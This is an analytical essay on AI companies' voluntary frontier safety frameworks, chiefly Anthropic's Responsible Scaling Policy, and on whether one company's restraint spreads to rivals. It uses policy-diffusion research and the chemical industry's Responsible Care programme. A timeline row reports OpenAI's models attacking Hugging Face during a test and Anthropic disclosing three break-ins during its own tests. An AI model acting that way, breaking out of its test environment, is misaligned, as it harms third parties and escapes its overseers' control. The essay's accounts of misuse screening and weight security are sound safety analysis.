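# AI companies' voluntary safety commitments as evidence on whether restraint spreads

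## What the companies promised, and what would show that restraint spreads

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it will do about them. The idea came in 2023 from METR, then called ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September of that year and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The dangers these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

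Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability. That level is called the capability threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions under which the company would halt development in only eight. All twelve describe some safeguards for models in use.

The companies made these promises voluntarily while competing hard with one another, so their record is a reasonable place to look for evidence on whether one actor's restraint leads its competitors to hold back too.

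### One commitment from start to finish

Anthropic's rule on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is a useful example because the company has had to apply it. Anthropic groups its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. The levels are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The details below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when the company first moved a model up to ASL-3.

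The threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.

Anthropic tests models in two stages. It first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if its "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, has risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. It then gets the full assessment, in which staff map out how an attacker might use it, test it on the relevant tasks, and roughly forecast how much its scores would rise with further training. They test versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a real attacker might steal the model or find a way around its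 refusals.

The burden of proof matters more here than any single test. Anthropic must show that a model falls well short of the threshold. If it cannot, it must apply the stricter safeguards, even if it has not found the model to be dangerous. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to meet two standards. Under the deployment standard, it must make the model robust against persistent attempts to misuse it. Under the security standard, it must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by criminals, activists and most other attackers, though not by a state that singles Anthropic out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company took. Separate AI models screen requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information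 about biological weapons. Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways past the screening. Access to the weights requires two people's approval, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to steal so large a file unnoticed.

If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic may use stopgaps that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or handing certain topics to a weaker model. If no stopgap is good enough, it must withdraw the model and offer a weaker one instead, and if the gap is in security, it must delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until the security standard is in place. This pause doesn't depend on the deployment standard, so training may continue while the protections against misuse are incomplete. Anthropic expected to need the harsher measures rarely.

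The first real test of the rule came in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but released it with them as a precaution. It was already developing these protections in October 2024, and after the launch of Sonnet 3.7 it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model whether or not that model proved to need them. The provisions for missing safeguards therefore never applied. The screening used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, and Anthropic (2026) later called the costs of ASL-3 to the company reasonable. Opus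 4 is therefore good evidence that a company will accept a moderate burden to keep such a promise, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held the model back if the safeguards had been late.

### The record in dates

OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and the total later rose to twenty. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* says the commitments include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the companies cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The British government maintains the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

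Revisions came next, and Anthropic maintains a dated list of its own. The latest version here is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic later slowed their model development. OpenAI explained its slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Liu (2026) described its extent in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported on Anthropic's delay.

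| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's RSP, version 1.0, takes effect | Anthropic |
| Before 21 May 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks | METR |
| 21 May 2024 | The British government publishes the Seoul commitments; sixteen companies have signed | METR |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP version 2.0 takes effect; the interval between tests grows from three months to six | Anthropic |
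| 7 February 2025 | The British government updates its page with further signatories | *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP version 2.2 takes more kinds of insider out of the scope of ASL-3 security | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with frameworks and twenty Seoul signatories | METR |
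| 24 February 2026 | RSP version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry | Anthropic |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP version 3.4 takes effect | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | During a test, OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; Anthropic discloses three break-ins during tests of its own | Liu |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it stopped part of its training for two weeks; its largest planned run stays on hold | Liu |
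| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls on the industry to slow down | Ortutay |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks in training the next Claude model | Ortutay |
| December 2026 | The delay continues, with the start of training now set for January | Gangwar |

### Why it matters whether rivals follow

Some proposals for limiting AI would have one country stop or slow its own development before any treaty exists. The value of such a step depends partly on whether rivals would follow.

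Whether a country should pause depends partly on how likely its rivals are to follow. Suppose that a pause benefits the country by B if its rivals also pause and harms it by C if they carry on, and that they would certainly carry on if the country did nothing. If p is the probability that they follow, the pause is worth making when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If an unmatched pause does three times as much harm as a matched one does good, the country needs to be more than 75% confident that its rivals will follow. If the harm and the good are equal, it needs to be more than 50% confident. C could also be negative, because a country whose own models are the main danger could gain by pausing alone. Its decision would then not depend on whether its rivals followed.

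Anthropic has made arguments on both sides of whether restraint spreads. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, the company described its policy as a unilateral step and said it wanted every frontier developer to take a similar one. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies to improve their safety practices. By 2026 Anthropic was warning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it added that this had not yet happened. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei applied a similar worry to states. Ortutay reports that he argued for slowing down but against a full stop, partly to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first.

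### Three things that can spread

"Restraint" covers behaviour of very different prices, and a finding about one kind may tell us little about another.

Written adoption means publishing a framework or signing a pledge, whatever the company does afterwards. It takes some staff time and may embarrass the company later, but it doesn't require giving up customers or delaying training.

Costly safeguards are protections that use money or computing power, or inconvenience customers. Examples include the screening on Claude Opus 4 and the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026. Liu reports that OpenAI estimates this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company can use safeguards like these and still release its next model on time.

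Actual delay means that a company trains or releases a model later than it could have. This behaviour matters most to a country thinking of stopping first, but it also has the fewest recorded examples. Twenty companies signed at Seoul or afterwards, and the table lists two training delays, both from the second half of 2026. Costly restraint means costly safeguards and actual delay, both of which put a company at a disadvantage against its rivals.

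The number of companies that signed commitments does not show that pauses spread. Restraint could also spread without published commitments, since a company might copy a rival's safeguards under pressure from customers and never publish anything about them.

### Four tests for saying that one actor moved another

Two companies may behave alike without either having influenced the other. The arithmetic above assumed that rivals would not pause on their own, but in reality there might be some probability, q, that they would. The leader's restraint adds the difference between p and q. If several companies slow down in the same autumn, that difference could be large or zero. Four tests help to distinguish these cases.

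1. **The follower moved later.** This is the easiest test to apply and the easiest to pass, since in any industry somebody always moves second. It is most useful for ruling claims out: OpenAI's pause of August 2026 cannot have been a response to the delay that Anthropic announced that November.

2. **The follower copied recognisable content.** Details that a company would be unlikely to arrive at by itself point to a source, in the way that a shared misprint points to a copied text. OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets one biological threshold at help for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which is close to Anthropic's wording. Such a likeness can still come from a common ancestor. Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals and government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States, so two similar frameworks may both descend from those.

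3. **The follower bore a cost.** A company that gives something up has shown more than agreement. Adding a name to the Seoul list would fail this test, while leaving expensive chips idle for two weeks would pass it. Outsiders often cannot see the cost, however. Liu reports that some online commenters wondered whether laboratories might cite safety to explain training runs that were going badly, in which case a pause would cost much less than it appeared to.

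4. **The follower was not responding to a shared cause.** A shared cause is an event or pressure that acts on several companies at once and can make them behave alike without one following another. The attack on Hugging Face gave every large developer a reason to tighten its controls, whatever OpenAI then chose to do. Laws can work the same way. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks, so a company that publishes one today may simply be complying.

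The fourth test is the hardest because shared causes are usually present, and a company can respond to an accident and to a rival in the same week. Companies' own explanations help only a little, since a leader has reason to claim that others followed it and a follower has reason to present the decision as its own. Anthropic reports that its RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The order of events supports this claim, but the claim must still pass the other three tests.

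All four tests also start from a company that acted. Companies that saw a rival hold back and carried on as before leave no document to examine, but any estimate of p has to count them too.

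## The view that a leader's restraint pulls rivals along

Anthropic has built much of its public strategy on the idea that restraint spreads. When it published the third version of its RSP in February 2026, it listed the four ways it had hoped the original policy would reduce risk and assessed how they had turned out.

- **Pressure inside the company.** If Anthropic could not train or launch a model without certain safeguards, its staff would build them sooner.
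- **A race to the top.** Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws.
- **Agreement about risks.** When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require them too.
- **Help with the hardest safeguards.** Anthropic expected that it could not manage some later safeguards alone. It hoped that by then the dangers would be plain enough for governments to step in.

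Anthropic thinks the policy succeeded in creating internal pressure and a race to the top. It says the policy led to better filters against misuse and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. It adds that some companies now run filters against biological weapons much like its own.

The attempt to build agreement mostly failed because the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Governments, especially the American federal government, also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The hardest safeguards may be impossible for any company to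 achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible".

By this account, written policies and a fairly affordable kind of filter spread to other companies. Anthropic had always expected that the most expensive measures would require other companies or governments to act with it, and by early 2026 they had not done so. Its claim that rivals follow its example therefore mainly concerns practices that a company can adopt while still competing.

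### How the pull is supposed to work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei defines a race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them to the rest of the industry. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He accepts that commercial competition also drives standards down, and sees the race to the top as a powerful way to counteract that.

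Recruitment is the force he describes in most detail. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

If this is right, a company that loses candidates because it lacks a practice would adopt it soon afterwards and mention it in its own recruiting. Companies that compete for the same researchers would adopt it first, and the practices that spread would be ones that job candidates can see from outside. Nobody has published a record to check these predictions against. Amodei doesn't name a practice or a rival, and "interested" could mean anything from asking a question in a meeting to changing a policy.

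Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the idea but questions how reliable candidates' praise is as a signal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice they don't much care about. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. They might still adopt it, and Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good. But a company that adopted a practice because of this mistake could drop it once it noticed that people accept its job offers anyway.

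Holden Karnofsky sees a further role for recruitment. He helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to the company's president, which gives him a large financial stake in it. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that a company's safety work can partly make up for the effort it takes, because it attracts talented people who give the company room to do more of it. But he also said that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would find hiring easier, because people who want to work at the frontier would go to them. Recruitment could therefore help a practice such as publishing test results to spread, but it could also benefit rivals that carry on when the leader delays a model.

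Amodei says only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the press. A company responding to customers would advertise that it had matched a rival's safeguard, perhaps after losing a contract. Amodei has also given evidence that customers can push the other way. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he said Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company.

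Press coverage has also had mixed results. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, brought up xAI, whose model Grok had begun to identify as Hitler and make antisemitic remarks. xAI appeared to be hiring as before despite the coverage. Karnofsky answered that xAI takes some precautions and has a frontier safety framework, though it may care less than other companies. He expects press coverage to work mostly by changing how employees feel about their employer. If so, it would have the least effect at companies whose employees are least worried.

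Karnofsky is most hopeful about a company taking a promising safeguard and fixing the many ways it breaks until competitors could adopt it with little money or effort. His example is the models that screen requests to Claude and its answers. Anthropic had to work hard to make the screening effective, and harder still to make it practical enough for others to copy. On this view, a follower would introduce a similar safeguard after the leader had shown how much money and effort it took, and would not adopt safeguards that took a lot of either.

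Other companies' filters against biological weapons fit this pattern. Anthropic doesn't name the companies, but outsiders can at least test a product for such a filter, while they can't check a recruit's conversation. It is harder to tell why a company installed a filter, because if its models had gained the same dangerous knowledge, it had reason to install one regardless of Anthropic's example.

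Some older methods have spread much further. Nearly all developers now use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Karnofsky counts this as a safety technique that caught on, but acknowledges that critics see it as a commercial innovation that makes models more useful. If the critics are right, its success is weak evidence about whether restraint spreads, since companies routinely copy profitable inventions.

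He also cites a precedent from farming, in which campaigners asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to sell only cage-free eggs. Once a few had agreed, many others quickly followed. He estimates that companies kept about half of these promises, maybe more, and says the campaign worked only because the changes were cheap. The pledges did spread through the industry, but campaigners supplied the pressure, so the case doesn't show that one company's example would have been enough.

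A published policy also gives other companies a model to copy, which makes writing their own easier. Their documents should then share the original's structure and some of its wording. This is the easiest of these effects to check, because the documents are public. However, Karnofsky and METR had been promoting the idea directly to companies, which they sensed wanted to be seen as responsible, so any likeness between frameworks could come from METR rather than from companies copying each other. Legislators can copy too. Karnofsky said in 2025 that most of the AI regulation that had passed or seemed likely to pass borrowed heavily from scaling policies.

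The best evidence from outside Anthropic is a statement by a rival, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access to a company to check its safety practices. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Altman called this "a great idea" and promised to do the same. Because he was crediting a competitor, his statement is more believable than a claim by Anthropic to have influenced its rivals. But it was a promise, and OpenAI would need to give evaluators real access before it counted as restraint that involved a real sacrifice.

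### Why a leader might pull harder, and the price of leading

Amodei believes that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. He wrote this in October 2026 in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who had listed ways in which Anthropic's conduct seemed to contradict its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply.

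Constantin summarises Amodei as making a stronger claim, that the strategy works only at the frontier. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei conceded the company could have handled better. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a company that isn't leading can still pull others along, though less powerfully. The difference matters because if safety were impossible from second place, almost any effort to stay ahead would be justified.

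A company's restraint may influence rivals more when that company is in the lead. The strongest company can recruit most easily, and a safeguard on the most successful model shows that safeguards are compatible with success. The same safeguard on a struggling company's model might be blamed for the company's trouble. But the example that Anthropic cites most often, its own RSP, dates from September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely regarded as the best model available. If the RSP did influence other companies, it did so while Anthropic was behind OpenAI.

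Amodei openly accepts the drawback that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. Calvin's list included Anthropic's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and its heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), one group found that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei replied to Calvin that the chips and the computing deals were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down.

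Amodei answered the broader charge with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One was to delay the general release of its Mythos models, which Anthropic first had in February 2026, until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence. He estimated that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also mentioned Anthropic's support for a Californian AI safety law at a time when regulation was unpopular, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

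Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them by other considerations, some of them not public. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence of what the company would choose freely. Even a freely chosen sacrifice is evidence only about the leader. Evidence that restraint pulls rivals along would be a rival holding back a comparable model because Anthropic had done so.

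Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, which draws its rivals into both races. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so getting other companies to copy them is a small benefit relative to the harm of faster progress. Anthropic could also avoid some of that harm by competing on safety while second, or tied for first, in AI development.

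Amodei's essay, which came first, contains a partial answer. He argues that several companies can build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part, so how they build it matters a great deal. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing leadership against acceleration, but believes its record validates the strategy overall.

Amodei compares the world with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist, while Mowshowitz compares it with one in which Anthropic is a close second. Leading is worthwhile only if the extra safety that rivals adopt because Anthropic is first, rather than a close second, outweighs the extra harm from the speed that being first adds. The spread of frameworks and filters doesn't show whether this is so, since they might have spread just as well from second place. Someone who thinks the best current practices are far from adequate will also expect little extra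 safety from Anthropic's lead, even if every rival copies those practices.

### The more limited defence

Karnofsky makes a smaller claim for scaling policies, telling 80,000 Hours that they had brought two benefits. The first was pressure inside the company. Soon after Anthropic adopted its RSP, its security team said it needed more staff to meet the requirements, and it got them. He also doubts that a busy company would have done all the tedious work of guarding against chemical and biological weapons without a written standard to meet. The second benefit was a working draft for legislators. Neither benefit depends on Anthropic's example influencing a rival, so both could be real even if the race to the top were weak.

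He is critical of much else. He thinks some of the security requirements addressed unlikely attacks. For example, a lone terrorist able to steal a model's weights, retrain the model and run it would probably have easier options. He also thinks some companies made promises they would not actually keep. Worst of all, in his view, people came to read the policies as promises to pause even if rivals did not, which he and METR had never intended. METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally dangerous models, provided it was open about doing so.

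The underlying disagreement is about what kind of race the companies are in. Karnofsky rejects the view, held by many people who worry about AI, that it is a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. He says too many of the companies don't believe in the dangers or don't mind them, and would greet Anthropic's withdrawal as wonderful news. He expects that even if everyone who shares his concerns left the industry, progress would slow only slightly, and mainly because fewer talented people would be working on it.

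If he is right, p (the chance that rivals pause if the leader does) and q (the chance that they pause even if it doesn't) are both close to zero for most companies. The leader's restraint could even make rivals less cautious, with p lower than q, because a wavering rival might see the leader's pause as its chance to win.

Wiblin objected that if all the leading companies had scaling policies, and each was going ahead only because the others might, they could surely agree to stop. Karnofsky said this should be solvable, and that companies could help by saying publicly that they would stop if the others did. He added, though, that the rest should act differently if a couple of companies had no such policy or ignored it. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop whatever his rivals did. In a less certain case, he would first ask whether a pause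 would alarm the world or only invite ridicule.

Karnofsky also does not think that every company has to follow for the effort to be worthwhile. If the companies with the best models and most of the customers take reasonable precautions, their AI systems could help detect and contain dangerous ones built elsewhere. Wiblin replied that a terrorist looking for help with a biological weapon needs only one careless company. Karnofsky accepts that attackers might have the advantage in biology, but thinks such cases have historically been rare. The argument works better for safeguards than for delay, because a company that stops while others continue may no longer have one of the best models.

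Karnofsky said in 2025 that he would have "egg on my face" if everyone in the industry secretly wanted to slow down. Fourteen months later, Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to slow down, and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's view, at least for one of Anthropic's largest rivals. But the people Karnofsky named were Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and developers in China, and his argument requires only a few companies that are determined to continue.

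## The view that outside pressure explains the spread and competition undoes it

There are two independent reasons to doubt that Anthropic's restraint leads its rivals to show restraint. Pressure from governments, evaluators and the prospect of law may have led every company to write a policy, in which case Anthropic's example added little. Companies may also copy only the measures that require little sacrifice. A rival might adopt a similar document, or even a similar filter, and still refuse to give up months of progress.

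### Four ways a policy spreads

Political scientists have studied a similar problem for decades, because cities, states and countries often pass much the same laws within a few years of one another. They call it diffusion when one government's choice influences another's. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes this from convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separate four routes, and each has a counterpart among AI companies.

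- Learning means adopting a policy because it has worked elsewhere. A company would be learning if it wrote a framework after seeing that Anthropic's had helped staff to build safeguards sooner.
- Imitation means copying somebody in order to be like them, whatever the policy does. Shipan and Volden's example is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. A company would be imitating if it published a framework because leading AI companies seemed to have one.
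- Competition means weighing what a policy will win or lose against rivals. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town. An AI company may worry in the same way about customers and recruits.
- Coercion means acting under pressure from somebody more powerful. The American federal government got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold money for highways. For an AI company, the pressure might come from a regulator, or from a government that hints at a law.

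All four routes usually make a city more likely to act once its neighbours have acted, so neighbours' behaviour alone isn't enough to identify which one was at work. Shipan and Volden studied three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, and gave each route its own measure. They measured learning by the share of the state's population that other cities' laws already covered, and competition by the number of people nearby who had no such law. They measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had acted, and coercion by what the state government had done. They also controlled for wealth, education and many other differences, because similar cities may pass similar laws independently.

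Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four routes. A 10% rise in the population covered elsewhere in the state went with a 49% rise in a city's odds of passing a law. Cities were less likely to pass a law when more people in the surrounding area weren't covered by one. State laws that barred cities from making their own rules cut the odds by 94%. A city was also three times as likely to act if its nearest bigger neighbour had done so. This estimated effect of following a leader shrank by more than half once they accounted for the other routes, mainly because much of what had looked like imitation was learning.

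Nobody can repeat this analysis for AI. Shipan and Volden had more than 30,000 observations, while only twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. The evidence has to come instead from dates, wording and what companies said at the time.

The outside-pressure objection holds that companies adopted safety policies mainly because governments pressed them to. If officials were going to ask every large developer for a safety policy, q (the chance that rivals would act without a leader's example) was already high for adopting written policies, and Anthropic's example could add little. On this view, companies should have published around the dates that governments set, and those facing the most official pressure should have published first. Companies should also relax their policies when governments lose interest, whatever the leader does. That last prediction can be tested, because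 Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that governments had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

A reasonable reply is that outside pressure may be how a leader's example reaches its rivals, because officials find it easier to demand something that a company has already shown to be possible. But this holds only if officials would have asked for less without Anthropic. They might have asked for as much anyway, since METR was promoting the same idea to companies and could have promoted it to governments too.

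### What Responsible Care changed

The chemical industry is a well-measured case of companies adopting a common code under pressure. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

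This origin is typical. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe or untrustworthy. In chemicals, a shared cause was enough to produce a shared code, and no company had to go first.

According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Companies set their own targets because the codes told them, for example, to keep reducing their waste but not by how much. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so, and competition law limited the penalties it could impose. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet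 glove, but no iron fist". Frontier safety frameworks are similar in one important respect, since AI companies also largely choose their own thresholds.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 to find out whether the programme reduced pollution. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme did harm, but they are fairly confident that it didn't make members improve faster.

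The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and members' factories became much cleaner after the code was introduced. Somebody who looked only at members might have credited the code, but the comparison with non-members undermines that conclusion. King and Lenox also found that non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members did not. They suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

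All such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors, such as the characteristics of a company's other plants, that affected its decision to join but should not have affected pollution at the plant in question. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year over the same period.

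For accidents, however, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a model in which members would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme. Their slides on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. A second method, which matched similar plants, also found a reduction, but of only 0.66.

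Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to how much each goal benefited a company. Preventing accidents lowers insurance and legal costs, and managers can do much of it by paying more attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may bring in no money, because several of the chemicals were unregulated. If they are right, members followed only the part of the code that suited them.

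Stronger enforcement is the obvious remedy, and the American nuclear industry offers some support for it. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the industry's self-regulation highly successful. It had fewer companies and weaker competition, and its association could report a bad plant to the government regulator. The association did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Outside checks alone may achieve less. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

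Responsible Care has meanwhile spread to nearly 70 countries, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care by the Numbers*. It may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. Companies can therefore benefit from adopting a code even when it changes little about how they run their plants.

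In the chemical industry, the trade association wrote the codes for all its members, so there was no test of whether other companies would follow one company's example. The case makes it more plausible that outside pressure alone could have produced a dozen AI frameworks, but it can't show that pressure did so.

### Why a careful company might not stop alone

Anthropic itself has made many of the arguments for the second doubt, that competition undoes the spread of restraint. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the company's change of approach to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all acted but no one wants to act alone. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. But the danger to the public comes from all companies' models together. A careful company that stopped alone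 would let the least careful set the pace, and would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

METR raised this worry in its original proposal for the policies, warning that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead "as fast as they can" (quoted in Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). By 2026 it was clearer how much a cautious developer might have to slow down. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. He thought this would mean pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

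Karnofsky wants companies to seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A company that follows this rule will first adopt effective safeguards that do little harm to its business, and may never adopt the ones that do more. One of Anthropic's promises has a similar limit. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard, Anthropic will try hard to match it, provided the cost is similar to the competitor's or lower. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model to do so. Its promise would help safeguards spread between companies, but it doesn't cover restraint that would make a company fall behind its competitors.

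Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), agree that the collective action problem is real, but they see a drawback in giving up the promise to pause. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that it might have prompted others to work together to solve the problem. Karnofsky replies that as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous, most people would see a pause as a false alarm.

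Anthropic's argument is weaker where it assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than those that would overtake it. Any company can believe this about itself. If two companies each think the other is reckless, both will carry on and cite the collective action problem. The argument is weaker still if the careful company's own models are a large part of the risk.

### How a small change can alter the game

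A rival will match a company's restraint only if what it gains in staff, customers, legal safety and avoided accidents outweighs the time it loses. Under Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation, preventing accidents met this condition in the chemical industry, but cutting pollution did not.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on it. Two similar companies must each decide whether to spend three months finishing safeguards before training their next model. The table shows how many millions of dollars one of them gains or loses by holding back instead of starting training right away.

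| Invented values | If the rival holds back | If the rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 10 |
| Customers | 15 | 5 |
| Legal safety | 20 | 20 |
| Avoided accidents | 30 | 15 |
| Total gain | 75 | 50 |
| Cost of lost time | 80 | 120 |
| Net result | −5 | −70 |

A delay hurts a company more when its rival carries on, because the rival's new model will take customers away. The company also gains less from avoiding accidents of its own, because the public may blame the whole industry for an accident at the rival, as it did after Bhopal.

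Both net results are negative, so the company does better by carrying on, whether or not its rival holds back. The rival reasons the same way. If each would be 40 better off with both holding back than with both carrying on, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both carry on and miss out on the 40.

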